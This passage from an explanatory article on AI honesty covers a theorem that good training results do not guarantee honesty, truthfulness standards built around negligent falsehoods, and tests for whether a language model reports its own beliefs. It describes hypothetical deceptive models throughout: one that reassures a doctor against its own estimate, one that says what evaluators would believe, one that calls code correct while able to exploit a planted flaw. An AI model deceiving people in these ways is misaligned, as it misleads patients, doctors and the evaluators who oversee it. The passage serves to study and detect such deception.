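The second assumption almost always holds. The third is more doubtful, because real training starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps, so it probably does favour some solutions. Experiments are needed to find out whether it favours honest ones. The theorem shows that good results in training don't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. The fourth assumption makes the problem easier than it is. If a system's states match no human concept, as Coelho Mollo and Millière thought possible, it may be unclear what an honest answer to a human question would be.

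Friedl and colleagues say they use "belief" and "knowledge" in a common-sense way, without claiming that an AI system has a mind or is conscious. Someone who thinks machine beliefs are only an observer's description can therefore accept the theorem. But the theorem would then be about systems that fit the description, and people would still have to find out whether a particular language model does.

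### Requiring true statements instead

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested avoiding these difficulties by holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, which depend on what a system says and not on what it believes. In particular, they proposed penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as probably false. An investigator could apply this standard without looking inside the system or settling whether it has beliefs.

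Requiring an AI system to avoid negligent falsehoods is often better than requiring it not to lie. A hospital that finds a false statement about a patient's medication can correct it and hold the supplier responsible, whether the model was lying or mistaken. A system does not violate the requirement if it was wrong through no fault of its own, for example because it relied on a laboratory report that nobody had reason to doubt.

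Still, the requirement misses some failures of honesty, such as a model that tries to deceive but happens to say something true. The hospital would want to know about that model, because its next attempt might succeed. The requirement also depends on someone being able to establish the truth, or at least what the evidence supported, so it helps little when the system knows more about a question than anyone who could judge its answer.

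If designers want a guarantee that a system will never assert anything false, the truth of a statement becomes a necessary condition for asserting it. By Moses's principle, the system must then know that the statement is true, at least if its local state determines what it says. This is only the weak kind of knowledge that a cash machine can have, but it requires enough information to rule out every possible situation in which the statement is false. No one can give such a guarantee for a language model that answers questions about almost anything. A requirement that 99 per cent of its statements be true is more realistic, and doesn't imply that the model knows any particular one of them to be true.

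### When designers can test for belief

Engineers can check by calculation whether a machine with a limited number of states, such as the robot, meets a requirement about knowledge. They list the situations that can arise and see whether the required fact holds in all those that look the same to the machine. The calculation can become unmanageable for larger systems. Huang and van der Meyden note that even deciding whether an instruction about knowledge can be carried out is intractable in general, so they look for approximations that a computer can work out in a reasonable time. The answer can also be wrong if the engineers' list of situations is wrong.

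A test of a language model's honesty has to sample its answers, because nobody can list every situation it might face. The kidney disease study by Smolin and Wilder suggests how this could work. A hospital could infer the model's degree of belief about a patient from its answers to neutral prompts, then ask about the same patient in a conversation where the model has some motive to reassure the doctor. The hospital's contract with the supplier might forbid the model from telling the doctor that the patient is healthy if the neutral answers imply a probability of disease above 80 per cent. The hospital and the supplier could then agree on whether the model had passed, even if they disagreed about whether it really believes anything.

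Such a test works only if the model's neutral answers are consistent with each other, as they were for the strongest models in that study. If a model calls a patient ill in one wording and healthy in another, it has no settled belief that its statement to the doctor could contradict. The hospital should then report that the model is inconsistent, not that it is honest or dishonest. The test also has to allow for the same model sincerely giving different answers in two conversations. Asking the neutral questions in a copy of the same conversation, just before any motive to lie appears, would make the comparison fairer.

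If evaluators are right about every test question, they can't use behaviour alone to distinguish an honest model from one that says what they would believe. Reading the model's internal activity might help, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that depends on behaviour. But researchers usually train truth probes on statements whose truth people already know, so a probe might learn to detect what people would believe instead of what is true, since both fit the labels.

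Researchers can test whether a model reports what it believes by creating cases in which they know more than the evaluators do. They could plant a subtle flaw in a piece of code, confirm that experienced engineers miss it, and check that the model can exploit the flaw when a task rewards doing so. If the model then tells the engineers that the code is correct, that is good evidence that it isn't reporting what it believes. If it reports the flaw, that is evidence of honesty about flaws of this kind. Researchers can't make this comparison for a flaw that no person has found.
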